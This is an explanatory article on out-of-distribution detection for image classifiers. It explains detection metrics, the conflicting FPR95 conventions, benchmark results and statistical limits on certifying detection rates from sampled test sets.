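# Certifying out-of-distribution detection beyond sampled test sets

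## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what its rates mean

An out-of-distribution detector checks each input to a machine-learning system and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the system's training data. This is useful because a trained classifier gives an answer for every input. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a user who uploads a selfie to a food classifier. Without a detector, the classifier labels the selfie as some dish. In a self-driving car, an alarm would hand control back to the driver.

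Suppose a supplier claims that its out-of-distribution detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. The usual evidence for such a claim is a test on a few collections of unfamiliar inputs. A buyer can't judge that evidence without knowing what the supplier treated as unfamiliar, how often the detector also flags ordinary inputs, and what the 95% is a percentage of. A common convention in research papers makes the last of these easy to get wrong.

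### Ordinary inputs and outliers

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the system's training data. Any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways an input can differ from the training data. Under semantic shift, the input shows a kind of thing that the training data did not contain, such as the selfie. Under covariate shift, the input shows a familiar kind of thing with a changed appearance, as when a classifier of photographs receives a sketch. Most detection research aims to detect semantic shift. By that standard, a blurred photograph of a dog is still an ordinary input for a dog classifier, and a detector that flags it has made a mistake.

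*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, formally defines when a source of inputs Q is out-of-distribution relative to the in-distribution source P. For every share δ below 100%, there must be a region of possible inputs (with their labels) that holds more than δ of Q's probability and less than any positive amount of P's. In plainer terms, nearly everything Q produces is something P would practically never produce. This definition applies to whole sources, not single pictures. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead defines outliers as the set of all possible images outside the in-distribution region, including random pixel noise and photographs of unknown objects. The difference matters to the supplier's claim because "95% of outliers" has a definite meaning only if the outliers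 are drawn from a source Q or somebody specifies how much weight each part of the set gets.

Safety engineers use a different boundary, based on the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its operating domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, though the model may never have learned that sign because the training images hardly included it. Both signs are unfamiliar to the model, and a supplier could have tested a detector on one kind and sold it for detecting the other.

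Researchers also grade outliers by difficulty. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near outliers as differing from the training data only in what they show, and far outliers as also differing plainly in style. For a classifier of everyday objects, a photograph of an object it never learned is near and an image of a handwritten digit is far. The later version keeps this rule for small datasets but drops it for ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, because nobody can clearly define what resembles so many categories. For that dataset, Zhang and colleagues call an outlier set near if existing detectors do badly on it. This is a sensible way to organise a benchmark, but it makes the label depend as much on the detectors available at the time as on the images.

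### From a score to an alarm

A detector has two parts. The first is a score, a number computed from each input. The second is a threshold, a fixed value at which the alarm goes off. Papers differ on whether a high score means ordinary or strange; here a higher score always means more outlying. Many detectors are post-hoc, meaning that they read their score off a classifier somebody has already trained. Three such scores turn up constantly:

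- **Maximum softmax confidence.** A classifier produces one raw number, a logit, for each category, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. The detector takes the largest of these as the classifier's confidence and treats low confidence as a sign of an outlier.
- **Energy.** This score uses the logits z₁, …, z_K directly, as −log(exp z₁ + … + exp z_K), and a high value points to an outlier. It keeps information that softmax discards: logits of 10, 2 and 1 give exactly the same confidence as logits of 5, −3 and −4, but their energies are about −10 and −5.
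- **Distance in feature space.** The layers of a network turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the detector measures how far these lie from the features of the training data. The Mahalanobis version computes (φ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ), where φ is the input's feature vector, μ the average for one category and Σ the covariance that all categories share, and keeps the smallest value over the categories.

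Each of these scores measures unfamiliarity only indirectly, through a guess about how a network reacts to strange inputs, and the guess can fail badly. Krumpl and colleagues tested the energy score on an ImageNet classifier using images of handwritten digits, which are very unlike ImageNet photographs. In roughly five out of six comparisons, the detector rated the digit as more ordinary than the ImageNet photograph.

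### The rates, computed on ten pictures

The detection rate is the share of outliers that raise an alarm. An outlier that raises none is a miss, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that raise an alarm. Take ten invented scores for the food classifier, with an alarm at 0.50 or above:

| Picture | Source | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
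| Pizza | In-distribution | 0.05 | No |
| Salad | In-distribution | 0.15 | No |
| Wax fruit | Outlier | 0.25 | No |
| Dog biscuits | Outlier | 0.30 | No |
| Soup | In-distribution | 0.40 | No |
| Sushi | In-distribution | 0.45 | No |
| Selfie | Outlier | 0.60 | Yes |
| Half-eaten cake | In-distribution | 0.75 | Yes |
| Street scene | Outlier | 0.80 | Yes |
| Page of text | Outlier | 0.95 | Yes |

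Three of the five outliers trigger an alarm, so the detection rate is 60% and the miss rate is 40%. One of the five food pictures also triggers an alarm, which makes the false alarm rate 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 raises the detection rate to 100%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to 60%, with false alarms on soup, sushi and cake. A detection rate is uninformative on its own because a detector that raises an alarm on every input catches every outlier.

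AUC (area under the curve, often written AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution input, with ties counting half. The table's five outliers and five food pictures form 25 pairs. The wax fruit and the dog biscuits each outscore two of the food pictures, the selfie outscores four, and the street scene and the page of text each outscore all five. The outlier scores higher in 18 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.72, or 72%. Scoring inputs at random would give 50% on average.

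Researchers like AUC because it lets them compare detectors without choosing a threshold. But a buyer has to run the detector at one threshold, and AUC does not determine the error rates there.

### Which class is "positive"?

Besides AUC, most papers report the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, called "FPR at 95% TPR" or FPR95. Often the positive class is the *normal* inputs, as in Yang and colleagues' account of how researchers score anomaly detectors. A true positive is then a normal input that passes without an alarm, and a false positive is an outlier that the detector misses. Under this convention, FPR95 is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate, and the 95% in its name is not the share of outliers the detector catches.

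Zhang and colleagues do the opposite and count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the false alarm rate of a detector set to catch 95% of outliers. The two versions of FPR95 can differ a good deal. Ten pictures are too few to set a rate of exactly 95%, so this example uses 80%. If the detector must let 80% of the food pictures pass, the threshold is 0.50 and the FPR is the miss rate, 40%. If it must catch 80% of the outliers, the threshold drops to 0.30 and the FPR is the false alarm rate, 60%. AUC is the same under both conventions.

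Some papers don't make clear which class is positive. Krumpl and colleagues describe a threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution inputs as a 95% true positive rate, which makes their FPR95 a miss rate. But their paragraph on metrics does not name the positive class, and they ran their tests on the OpenOOD software, whose makers describe the reverse convention. The supplier's claim could rest on the same confusion. A reader who sees "95% TPR" in a paper may in good faith report that the detector catches 95% of outliers, when the figure means only that it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

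### How a benchmark tests a detector

The standard test treats one dataset as in-distribution and several unrelated ones as outliers. In the ImageNet-1K version of OpenOOD v1.5, a classifier trained on ImageNet scores 45,000 held-out ImageNet photographs. It also scores two near outlier sets, SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 categories outside the 1,000) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images), and three far sets. The testers compute an AUC for each outlier set and average within the near and far groups. A further 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,763 outlier images serve only for tuning the detector's settings, because earlier papers sometimes tuned on the same outliers they tested on, which inflates the results. Zhang and colleagues also reviewed more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern in the choice of outlier datasets, which makes it hard to compare results across papers.

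In a comparison of about 40 methods under one protocol, no method was best overall. The results also depended on which images counted as in-distribution. The AUC of softmax confidence on near outliers fell from 76% to 61% when the in-distribution set also included corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the same 1,000 categories.

A recent result gives an idea of the current level. The detector of Krumpl and colleagues, PRISM, joins features from shallow and deep layers into one long vector and finds the 512 directions in which the training data vary most. It then multiplies two quantities: the Mahalanobis distance within those directions and the squared length of whatever lies outside them. On ImageNet-1K, with a standard image classifier called ResNet-50, they report:

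| Outlier set | Group | AUC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (objects outside the 1,000 categories) | Near | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| NINCO (hand-picked objects) | Near | 83.4% | 70.3% |
| OpenImage-O (general photographs) | Far | 91.4% | 43.1% |
| iNaturalist (nature photographs) | Far | 93.6% | 36.3% |
| Textures (surfaces and patterns) | Far | 97.8% | 9.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) | Extreme | 99.4% | 0.0% |
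| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Extreme | 99.6% | 0.0% |

The headline average is an AUC of 90.0%, with each group weighted equally. The team added the "extreme" group to this benchmark to compare image domains on the same footing; without it, the average would be about 85%. Under either reading of FPR95, PRISM would be too weak for a buyer who expects near outliers. If FPR95 is the miss rate here, PRISM at a 5% false alarm rate catches 17% of the SSB-hard outliers and 91% of the textures, and it passes the supplier's 95% only on clothing and digits. If the other convention applies, PRISM set to catch 95% of the SSB-hard outliers would also flag 83% of ordinary photographs.

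Some of the failures on SSB-hard may come from flaws in the benchmark. Among the detector's most confident errors, Krumpl and colleagues found a "cruise liner" that PRISM had matched to the ImageNet category "ocean liner", and a "black olives" picture that showed a pizza. Accepting those images seems reasonable. They inspected examples but did not count such cases across the whole set, so the 68.8% may understate the detector's performance by an unknown amount. All seven rows also cover only outliers that somebody collected, so they don't show how the detector would perform on others.

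### What a certificate must name

From here on, a certificate is a proved statement about a detector, together with the inputs it covers and the assumptions it needs. The supplier's sentence cannot yet be proved because it lacks most of what such a statement must include.

The first item is the exact detector, including the network's weights, the preparation of the images, the score and the threshold. On the same five outlier sets with the same ResNet-50 design, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUC for the energy score of 76% on near outliers and 89% on far ones, while Krumpl and colleagues' figures average 54% and 51%. The two teams used differently trained weights, which is the most likely reason for the gap. "The energy score on ResNet-50" is therefore not a specific enough description of a detector to certify.

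The certificate must also specify which inputs it covers. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety claim about an autonomous system holds only within the system's defined operating domain. A detector is meant to flag inputs from outside that domain, so its certificate has to describe a set of those inputs, such as those from a named source of outliers or all images within a stated distance of a given image.

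A detection rate should be reported with its false alarm rate. Some certificates bound an AUC instead. Guaranteed AUC, for instance, replaces each test outlier's score with a proven worst case over small changes to the image.

The assumptions behind a rate also need to be written down. A common one is that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, independently of one another. Another, often unstated, is that nobody is trying to fool the detector. A rate measured on unaltered images does not measure how the detector performs on altered ones. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, describe how an attacker can search for a small change to an outlier that makes it pass as ordinary, and they regard even the best current detectors as highly susceptible.

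The last element is the confidence, which applies whenever the statement rests on a random sample. An unlucky sample can make a poor detector look good, and 99% confidence means that the method produces a false statement for at most 1% of samples. Confidence is separate from the rate, so a supplier might be 99% confident of a 95% detection rate. A purely mathematical proof about a fixed network doesn't need a confidence level.

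A complete version of the claim might read: "With 99% confidence, this network, using this score and an alarm threshold of 0.50, flags at least 95% of images from source Q and at most 5% of images from source P, provided that the test images were drawn independently from the two sources and no one alters the inputs." Large enough samples from P and Q could support that claim. But the supplier said "unfamiliar inputs", which doesn't specify a source to sample from.

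## Working out what a sampled test set can show

The supplier's claim of a 95% detection rate on "unfamiliar inputs" covers far more images than anyone could test, but a random sample of 59 outliers can be enough to support it. Choosing where to draw that sample from is harder, because there is no agreed source of outliers.

### How many images are possible

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size that many detection papers use, consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. Each number has 256 possible values, so there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible images. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, make the same count for images of 1200 by 1200 pixels and get more than 10^6,000,000. Most of these would look like noise to a person, so Goldman and Tsotsos also quote 10^400 as a very conservative lower bound on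 the number of images of that size that a camera could take.

They then ask whether a billion test images would be enough for a population of 10^20 images. If the sample is random, it hardly matters that it includes only one image in a hundred billion. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points in both a town of 100,000 and a country of 300 million.

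If p is the true rate and a tester draws n images at random from a population of N, the variance of the measured rate is p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1). The second factor is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the population, so the variance barely depends on N.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far a rate measured on a random sample is likely to be from the true rate, and the limit does not depend on N, the size of the space sampled. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, state it for test sets: with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate measured on n images lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true rate. For 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, that is 1.4 percentage points, whether the space contains 10^20 images or 10^7398.

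### When the sample isn't random

Goldman and Tsotsos accept that a large enough random sample gives accurate measurements, but they object that most image datasets aren't random samples. The people who build a dataset usually choose some categories, decide how many images each should have, and fill these quotas from search engines or with a camera. Statisticians call this quota sampling. An image that isn't on the internet can't enter a dataset scraped from it.

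To show what this does to a measured accuracy, Goldman and Tsotsos use a formula from survey statistics:

expected squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between an image being in the sample and the model getting it right, and σ² is the variance of the right-or-wrong results, which is at most 1/4. A detector tested on outliers gets an image right when it raises an alarm. A random draw makes the average of ρ² about 1/N, so N cancels and the error is about σ²/n, as in the poll. Any other way of collecting images can leave a larger correlation, and then N does not cancel. For a billion images out of 10^20, a correlation of three in ten million is enough to shift the measured rate by about five percentage points.

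The sample alone is not enough to calculate ρ, which also depends on how the model performs on the images left out. If we assume the worst possible value of ρ, the formula gives no useful limit on the error.

Goldman and Tsotsos also draw a stronger conclusion, but it depends on an unrealistically high correlation. They assume a correlation ρ of about 0.1, which counts as small in the social sciences, and find that a tester would need half of all possible images to get within five points. But by a bound in the same paper, ρ² can't exceed n/(N − n), where n is the sample size and N is the population size. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore impossible unless the sample contains about 1% of the population, and no real dataset comes near that. It is still true that if a way of collecting images makes the detector look five points too good, collecting more images in the same way won't correct the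 error. They cite one non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten.

### How many outliers a test needs

Suppose a tester can draw outliers at random from a source Q. If the detector misses a share p of Q's outliers, the chance that it catches all of n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. A detector that misses more than 5% of Q's outliers would therefore catch all 59 less than one time in twenty. If a detector catches all 59, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 95% of Q's outliers.

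For any confidence c, the number of outliers needed is ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. At 95% confidence and small p, this is about 3/p. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, propose the same formula for software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where a failure means mistaking a minor for an adult.

These numbers can be compared with the safety integrity levels that Goldman and Tsotsos quote from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body. For a part that a system uses only occasionally, each level limits the share of uses in which the part fails, and level 4 is the strictest. The table treats each outlier as one use and each miss as one failure.

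| Highest miss rate | Outliers needed, with no miss, at 95% confidence | Safety integrity level (failures per use) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 1 |
| 5% | 59 | |
| 1% | 299 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 |
| 0.000001% (10⁻⁸) | about 300 million | |

The last row has no level beside it because 10⁻⁸ is the level 4 limit for parts in continuous operation, which is measured in failures per hour. To convert it to a miss rate, an engineer must know how often outliers arrive. If one arrives every hour and every miss causes a failure, the detector may miss only one in 10⁸, and the test needs about 300 million outliers. If one arrives every thousand hours, the detector may miss one in 10⁵, and the test needs about 300,000.

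For occasional use, the required sample sizes are feasible. SSB-hard alone has more images than level 4 requires, though current detectors would fail such a test within the first few images.

Requiring higher confidence or allowing a few misses makes little difference to the number of outliers needed. Showing a 95% detection rate at 99% confidence takes 90 outliers with no misses. At 95% confidence, allowing one miss takes 93.

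The draws have to be independent, though. Fifty-nine frames from one video of a dog count as closer to one draw than to 59. A tester also can't count outliers found by searching for the detector's weak points, because those aren't drawn at random.

The confidence level also holds only for a single test of one finished detector. If a supplier tries 20 detectors that each miss just over 5% of outliers, and tests each on a fresh set of 59, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

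A tester can set the threshold after the test without weakening the bound, provided it is set exactly at the lowest score among n random outliers. The chance that the resulting miss rate exceeds p is still at most (1 − p)^n. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their threshold this way, at the point where the software catches every minor in the test set, though they warn that this could make the result too optimistic. The drawback is more false alarms. In their simulation with 60 minors, 82% of adults passed without a check. In the one with 600 minors, a single extreme age estimate pushed the threshold up to 26.9 years, and only 71% of adults passed.

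### No agreed source of outliers

So far we have assumed that Q is given. This is reasonable for in-distribution inputs, because they come from an actual distribution. Outliers can come from anywhere else, and each obvious way of choosing Q for them has a serious fault.

One option is to treat every possible image as equally likely, which a computer can do by picking each of the 3,072 numbers at random. The result is practically always coloured noise, because each value is independent of the one beside it, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours. The chance that every value in such an image lies within 16 levels of its left-hand neighbour is below one in 10^2,600, and even an image that met this condition would only be somewhat smooth.

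A detector that flags noise would pass the 299-outlier test on these images. The tester could then truthfully report, with 95% confidence, that it flags at least 99% of all possible 32 by 32 images. This would be no help to the food classifier, whose users upload selfies. (Measuring shares of the whole space has other uses, but estimating how many real outliers a detector will catch isn't one of them.)

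Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) face the same question in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* when they consider giving a classifier an extra category called "None". They ask whether "None" should cover every other possible image or only natural ones, and how a finite training set could capture its variety.

A more promising option is to record what the system receives in use. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. The collection can serve as a random sample of that hospital's X-rays if one assumes the X-rays don't change much from year to year. Using it for other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

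This approach takes a lot of work for outliers. If one input in 10,000 is an outlier, somebody has to inspect about three million inputs to find 299. A stable source is also harder to assume for outliers than for X-rays, since people install a detector partly to catch things that have never turned up before.

The last option is to use the benchmark collections. A benchmark with five outlier sets may contain tens of thousands of images but only five kinds of outlier source. Those datasets were not drawn at random from all the outlier datasets that could exist. Even if they had been, and a detector did well enough on all five, the zero-miss bound would show with 95% confidence only that it does well enough on at least 55% of such datasets.

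### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test to evaluate detectors on outliers from a new source. Many detectors need some outliers during development, if only to choose a threshold. In the usual two-dataset evaluation, developers fit the detector on one part of an outlier dataset and test it on another part of the same dataset. OD-test adds a third dataset. The detector learns to separate the source data from one outlier dataset, and testers measure how well it separates the source data from a different one.

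They ran this on seven image datasets, from small grey digits to 96-by-96-pixel colour photographs, and also used two kinds of random noise as outliers. They tested each method on all 308 compatible triplets and compared the results with those from 46 pairs under the usual evaluation. Ordinary inputs and outliers had equal weight, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

The largest drop came from the most direct approach, an ordinary neural network trained to tell the source data from the first outlier dataset. It was almost perfect on those two datasets, but its average accuracy was 68% on a third.

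Shafaei and colleagues found that, generally, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the first outlier dataset, the more the usual evaluation overstated its accuracy. This changed which detectors looked best, and ODIN came first in OD-test. ODIN rescales a classifier's softmax confidence, slightly alters the input and applies a threshold, so it has only a few settings to fit. Its average accuracy on the larger, more realistic images was still below 80%.

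Results also varied considerably around the averages. A simple method that compares an image's raw pixels with those of its nearest training images beat both softmax confidence and an ensemble of five networks overall. It did well on the small grey images but was close to guessing on the larger ones, so a different selection of datasets could easily have reversed the result.

OD-test is a better guide for choosing a detector than the two-dataset evaluation because it penalises detectors that recognise only the outliers they have seen. But it doesn't supply the missing Q, because the third dataset is also one that somebody collected, and the average gives all 308 triplets equal weight regardless of how often such outliers occur.

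### How much results still depend on the outlier set

Newer detectors still have the problem that OD-test exposed seven years earlier. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors on outliers and tested them both on new images from an outlier dataset used in the fitting and on a dataset left out of it. For a linear rule fitted to a network's features, with CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories) as the in-distribution data, the average AUC was 94.5% on the familiar dataset and 74.7% on the unfamiliar one. A score that used no outliers reached 80.8%, so the fitting had made detection worse on the unfamiliar dataset. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the fitted rule fell from 98.9% to 91.7%, still slightly better than the unfitted score's 89.1%.

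They explain the drop geometrically. A linear rule fitted to some outliers points from the ordinary data towards them, so it works on other outliers only to the extent that they lie in a similar direction. The loss in separation is ‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ), where Δ is the displacement from the ordinary data to the new outliers and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the outliers used for fitting. Across 11 ImageNet networks, the losses predicted by this formula had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses. There was no drop when Lee and Kang used a designated outlier dataset only to choose a single constant, which is somewhat reassuring for a buyer.

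Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tried to make testing more reliable with DCV-ROOD, an adaptation of cross-validation. In cross-validation, testers divide the data into parts and test on each part in turn after training on the rest. DCV-ROOD puts examples of every ordinary category in every part, but it keeps each outlier category within a single part, so a detector is never tested on an outlier category it was trained on.

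To check the procedure, they averaged 100 random splits for each of eight detectors as a reference, then ran DCV-ROOD ten times. Where the reference showed a statistically significant difference in detection rate between two detectors, DCV-ROOD found it in more than nine of the ten runs on average. This is good evidence that DCV-ROOD is a cheaper substitute for many random splits of the same datasets. The reference results also show how little a rate on one dataset says about another. These are the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data:

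| Outlier set | Mahalanobis distance | NNGuide | NNGuide, with outliers in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten other kinds of object) | 41% | 10% | 21% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) | 46% | 24% | 100% |
| Textures | 75% | 43% | 100% |
| Letters | 25% | 36% | 100% |
| Digits | 19% | 33% | 100% |

NNGuide adjusts a classifier's confidence according to how similar the input is to its nearest training images. Without outliers in training, the Mahalanobis detector is far better on textures and NNGuide is better on digits. If the outliers met in deployment were a mixture of textures and digits, NNGuide would catch more of them whenever textures made up less than about 31%. The Mahalanobis detector's overall rate could be anywhere from 19% to 75%, depending on the mixture of all five sets. More test images would make each row of the table more precise, but they wouldn't show which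 mixture to use.

For each result in the last column, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues trained the network on some categories of the outlier dataset and tested it on others. The network therefore can't rely on recognising a category from training, but the test images still come from the same dataset. Lee and Kang's results suggest that a detector can learn to recognise the dataset itself, which may account for part of the jump to 100%. A harder test would use outliers from a dataset left out of training entirely.

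Other recent tables show similar swings. *RankOOD* (2025) also uses CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data. It reports that an ensemble version of the Mahalanobis detector has an AUC of 98% on digits but 42%, which is worse than guessing, on Places365, a set of scene photographs. Plain softmax confidence gets 76% on digits and 79% on Places365.

Detection performance also depends on the network and the in-distribution data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) covers 56 models and attributes more than 20% of the variation in detection performance to interactions between models and detectors. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors built on models that match images with text. The detectors' ranking varied across 17 in-distribution datasets, and each detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one of them.

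De la Jara and colleagues also found a picture that appears in both ImageNet and Places, which older benchmarks use as an outlier set. If a detector sensibly accepts the picture as in-distribution, the benchmark counts that as a miss, as with the cruise liner in SSB-hard. They did not estimate how common such duplicates are.

### Carrying a rate over to other outliers

A detection rate measured on one source of outliers can give a lower bound on the rate for another, if we assume a limit on how far the two sources differ. Suppose a supplier has shown a detection rate of at least 99% on a source Q. Assume that at most 10% of the outliers in use come from elsewhere and the rest are distributed as in Q. Even if the detector misses every outlier from elsewhere, its overall detection rate is at least 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%.

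The detection rates on two sources can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of images. The distance is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same image. For handwritten digits and photographs of textures it is practically 1, so a detection rate on digits sets almost no limit on the rate for textures.

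The supplier could therefore make an honest claim about outliers in use by stating the 10% as an assumption next to the measured rate. A buyer could dispute that assumption, for instance by pointing to the kinds of input the system's users have sent before. Drawing more samples from Q could raise confidence in the 99%, but could not show that the 10% is right.

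## Stating a claim that could be proved

A claim that a detector catches at least 95% of outliers needs to state where the outliers come from, or at least limit the possible sources. The supplier could try to avoid arguing about the source by proving the claim for every possible one, but then the detector couldn't miss even one possible outlier, because a source might produce only that outlier.

### Why a rate needs a source

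Suppose a fixed detector always gives the same answer to the same input, and let S be a set of outliers, such as all selfies. A source Q is a probability distribution on S. The detection rate under Q is the probability that an input drawn from Q raises an alarm.

If every member of S raises an alarm, the rate is 100% under every Q. If some member x raises no alarm, one possible Q produces x every time, and the rate under that Q is 0%. The worst rate over all sources is therefore either 100% or 0%. A detector that misses one selfie in 10^400 has the same worst-case rate as one that misses them all.

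A detector that catches some members of S and misses others can have any detection rate, depending on how often Q produces each kind.

A source that sends the same picture forever may be unrealistic, although an attacker who has found a miss might do this. Excluding such sources requires a limit on Q, such as the earlier assumption that at most 10% of outliers come from elsewhere. Another possible limit is that Q never gives any group of inputs more than 20 times the probability that a reference distribution M gives it. If the detector misses 0.1% of S under M, its miss rate under Q is then at most 2%. Q can also be limited to mixtures of named sources. If the detector catches at least 95% of the outliers from each of five sources, it catches at least 95% from any mixture of the five, because the mixture's rate is a weighted average of their rates.

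Some detectors add random noise to their input, so the same picture may raise an alarm on one run and not on the next. For these detectors, the worst-case rate is the lowest alarm probability of any member of S, which can lie between 0 and 1.

### A food classifier with four possible inputs

Two theorems establish a related point about detection in general, and a small example illustrates both. Suppose a food classifier can receive only four pictures. Its detector is given the exact probability that the ordinary source P produces each one. It gives rarer pictures higher scores and raises an alarm on two of the four, the soup and the selfie.

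| Picture | Ordinary source P | Outlier source Q | Outlier source R | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 40% | 80% | 0% | No |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Soup | 20% | 20% | 0% | Yes |
| Selfie | 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes |

The false alarm rate is 20%. The detector flags everything from R but only 20% of what comes from Q. A pizza picture from Q counts as an outlier here because of its source, although P produces the identical picture.

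Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, a paper about a detector that uses a network's gradients, prove a "no free lunch" theorem: for any detector and any ordinary source, some outlier source makes the detector no better than random guessing. They assume that a test input is equally likely to come from either source. If A is the set of inputs that raise an alarm, the probability of an error is

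½ × (P(A) + 1 − Q(A)) = ½ × (1 + P(A) − Q(A)).

Guessing has an error of 50%, so the detector beats guessing only if its detection rate Q(A) is higher than its false alarm rate P(A). Any Q with Q(A) ≤ P(A) therefore defeats it. In the table, both rates are 20% and the error is 50%. A source that sends only pizzas would raise the error to 60%.

This theorem is weaker than it may seem, because Q = P also satisfies the inequality, and a detector isn't expected to distinguish a source from itself. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves a stronger result by constructing, for any score, a single Q that differs from P and makes every threshold fail. The only condition is that the score sometimes gives different ordinary inputs the same value. This is practically certain for images, since a 32-bit score has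 only about four billion possible values.

Their construction has three steps:

1. Group together the inputs that have the same score. In the table, pizza and salad form one group because P produces them equally often.
2. Move probability around within a group but keep each group's total unchanged. Q moves salad's 40% to pizza.
3. Compare the scores. Inputs from Q now have exactly the same distribution of scores as inputs from P, so any alarm rule based on the score flags both equally often.

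At every threshold the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, so the AUC is 50%. A different score could detect this Q, but it would fail on another Q.

A detector designed for Q could do better by flagging only pizza. This catches 80% of Q's pictures at a 40% false alarm rate, which gives an error of 30%. No rule has a lower error, because P and Q both produce pizza and soup. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove more generally that if an outlier source sometimes produces inputs that P can produce, no detector can separate the two perfectly.

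Neither theorem rules out a proof that the detector flags selfies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath construct a Q that produces only inputs that P also produces. In the proof by Seleznova and colleagues, a source can defeat a detector with no false alarms only if the detector accepts everything the source sends. If the detector accepts only inputs that P can produce, such a source sends only ordinary inputs.

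Seleznova and colleagues therefore redefine an outlier as any input outside the support of P, which is roughly the set of inputs that P can produce. The ideal detector flags every outlier. This definition doesn't involve Q, and it makes the selfie an outlier and the pizza ordinary. But a developer has only a sample from P, which doesn't show exactly where the support ends.

### What a learner needs to know about the outliers

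A separate group of theorems concerns whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from ordinary data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, start with a collection of possible pairs, each with an ordinary source and an outlier source. The algorithm is given the collection but not the actual pair, and it trains only on ordinary examples. It selects a detector from a fixed set. Detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best detector in the set, at a rate guaranteed for every pair.

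They find a condition that any learnable collection must meet. Let α be the share of test inputs that are outliers. The condition is

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest false alarm rate + α × lowest miss rate,

where each "lowest" is over the whole menu. (Their version also counts errors in naming the category of an ordinary input.) If the menu includes "never raise an alarm" and "always raise an alarm", both terms on the right are zero, so some rule or series of rules must get arbitrarily close to perfect. P and Q in the table fail the condition. With α = 50%, the lowest overall error is 30%.

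The condition is necessary because the training data don't reveal α. If outliers from Q are very rare, the learner should accept pizzas, but if outliers are very common, it should flag pizzas. The training sample looks the same in both cases, so the learner needs one rule that is close to the best for every α.

It follows that detection is not learnable if the collection contains every possible pair and the menu has at least two different alarm rules. Fang and colleagues then consider only pairs with disjoint supports, meaning that the two sources share no inputs. Detection is still not learnable if the menu has a finite VC dimension, can flag any given input, and includes rules that accept unlimited numbers of inputs. The VC dimension, a measure of the menu's capacity, is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into "alarm" and "no alarm" in every possible way. In ordinary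 classification, a finite VC dimension is normally enough for learning. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC.

Digital images are finite in number, and Fang and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed when the set of inputs is finite and the supports are disjoint. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the rules it chooses from must include every possible alarm rule except perhaps "always raise an alarm". With four images, that means at least 15 of the 16 rules. With 10^7398 images, specifying one rule takes about 10^7398 bits, while a network with a billion 32-bit weights has about 3 × 10^10 bits.

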